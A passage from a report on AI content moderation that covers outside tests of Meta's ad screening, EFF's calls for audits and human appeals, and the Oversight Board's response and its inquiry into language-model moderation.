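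Outsiders can also test for misses by submitting violations themselves. Before the Brazilian election, Amnesty International set up 15 advertisements containing AI-generated political disinformation, and Meta failed to block most of them. In a similar test by the campaign group Eko, Meta approved 87% of the group's advertisements. These tests were small, covered only advertising and don't show which software made the decisions. But they revealed errors that no appeal would have, in the same country where Meta wrongly restricted a president's campaign.

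### The EFF and the Oversight Board's inquiry

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, accepts that platforms will keep using AI to moderate. In a two-part series from July 2026, it acknowledges that automation can spare people from viewing horrific material and might become more accurate over time. It objects that companies have expanded automation without the safeguards that would make it accountable.

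EFF wants automated systems to assist human moderators instead of replacing them, which conflicts with Meta's 90% goal. It also wants regular audits, especially of moderation in less common languages and conflict zones, and quick appeals that are decided by people and let users supply context. That context could help correct wrongful flags like those on Reddit replies and reclaimed slurs. EFF also opposes laws that would effectively force platforms to automate.

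The Oversight Board has been more welcoming. In March, its four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) said in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the new systems could reduce wrongful removals and give users better explanations. They also warned about sarcasm, coded language and invented facts, and urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. The 13% and 10% averages give far less detail than the co-chairs requested.

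On October 1 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into how companies should use language models for moderation. The Board asked the public how the models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, which cases should go to a person, how appeals should work and how to audit the systems.

In response, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, described an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for "Jews", which sounds like "juice". The caption contains no slur or threat, so a model has to combine the picture, the number and the pun to recognise that the video celebrates the Holocaust.

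The Board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry based on what it learned from its access to Meta's system, but it doesn't seem to have done so yet. Because that access was confidential, the guidance may not include the error counts that outsiders would need to check Meta's claims.
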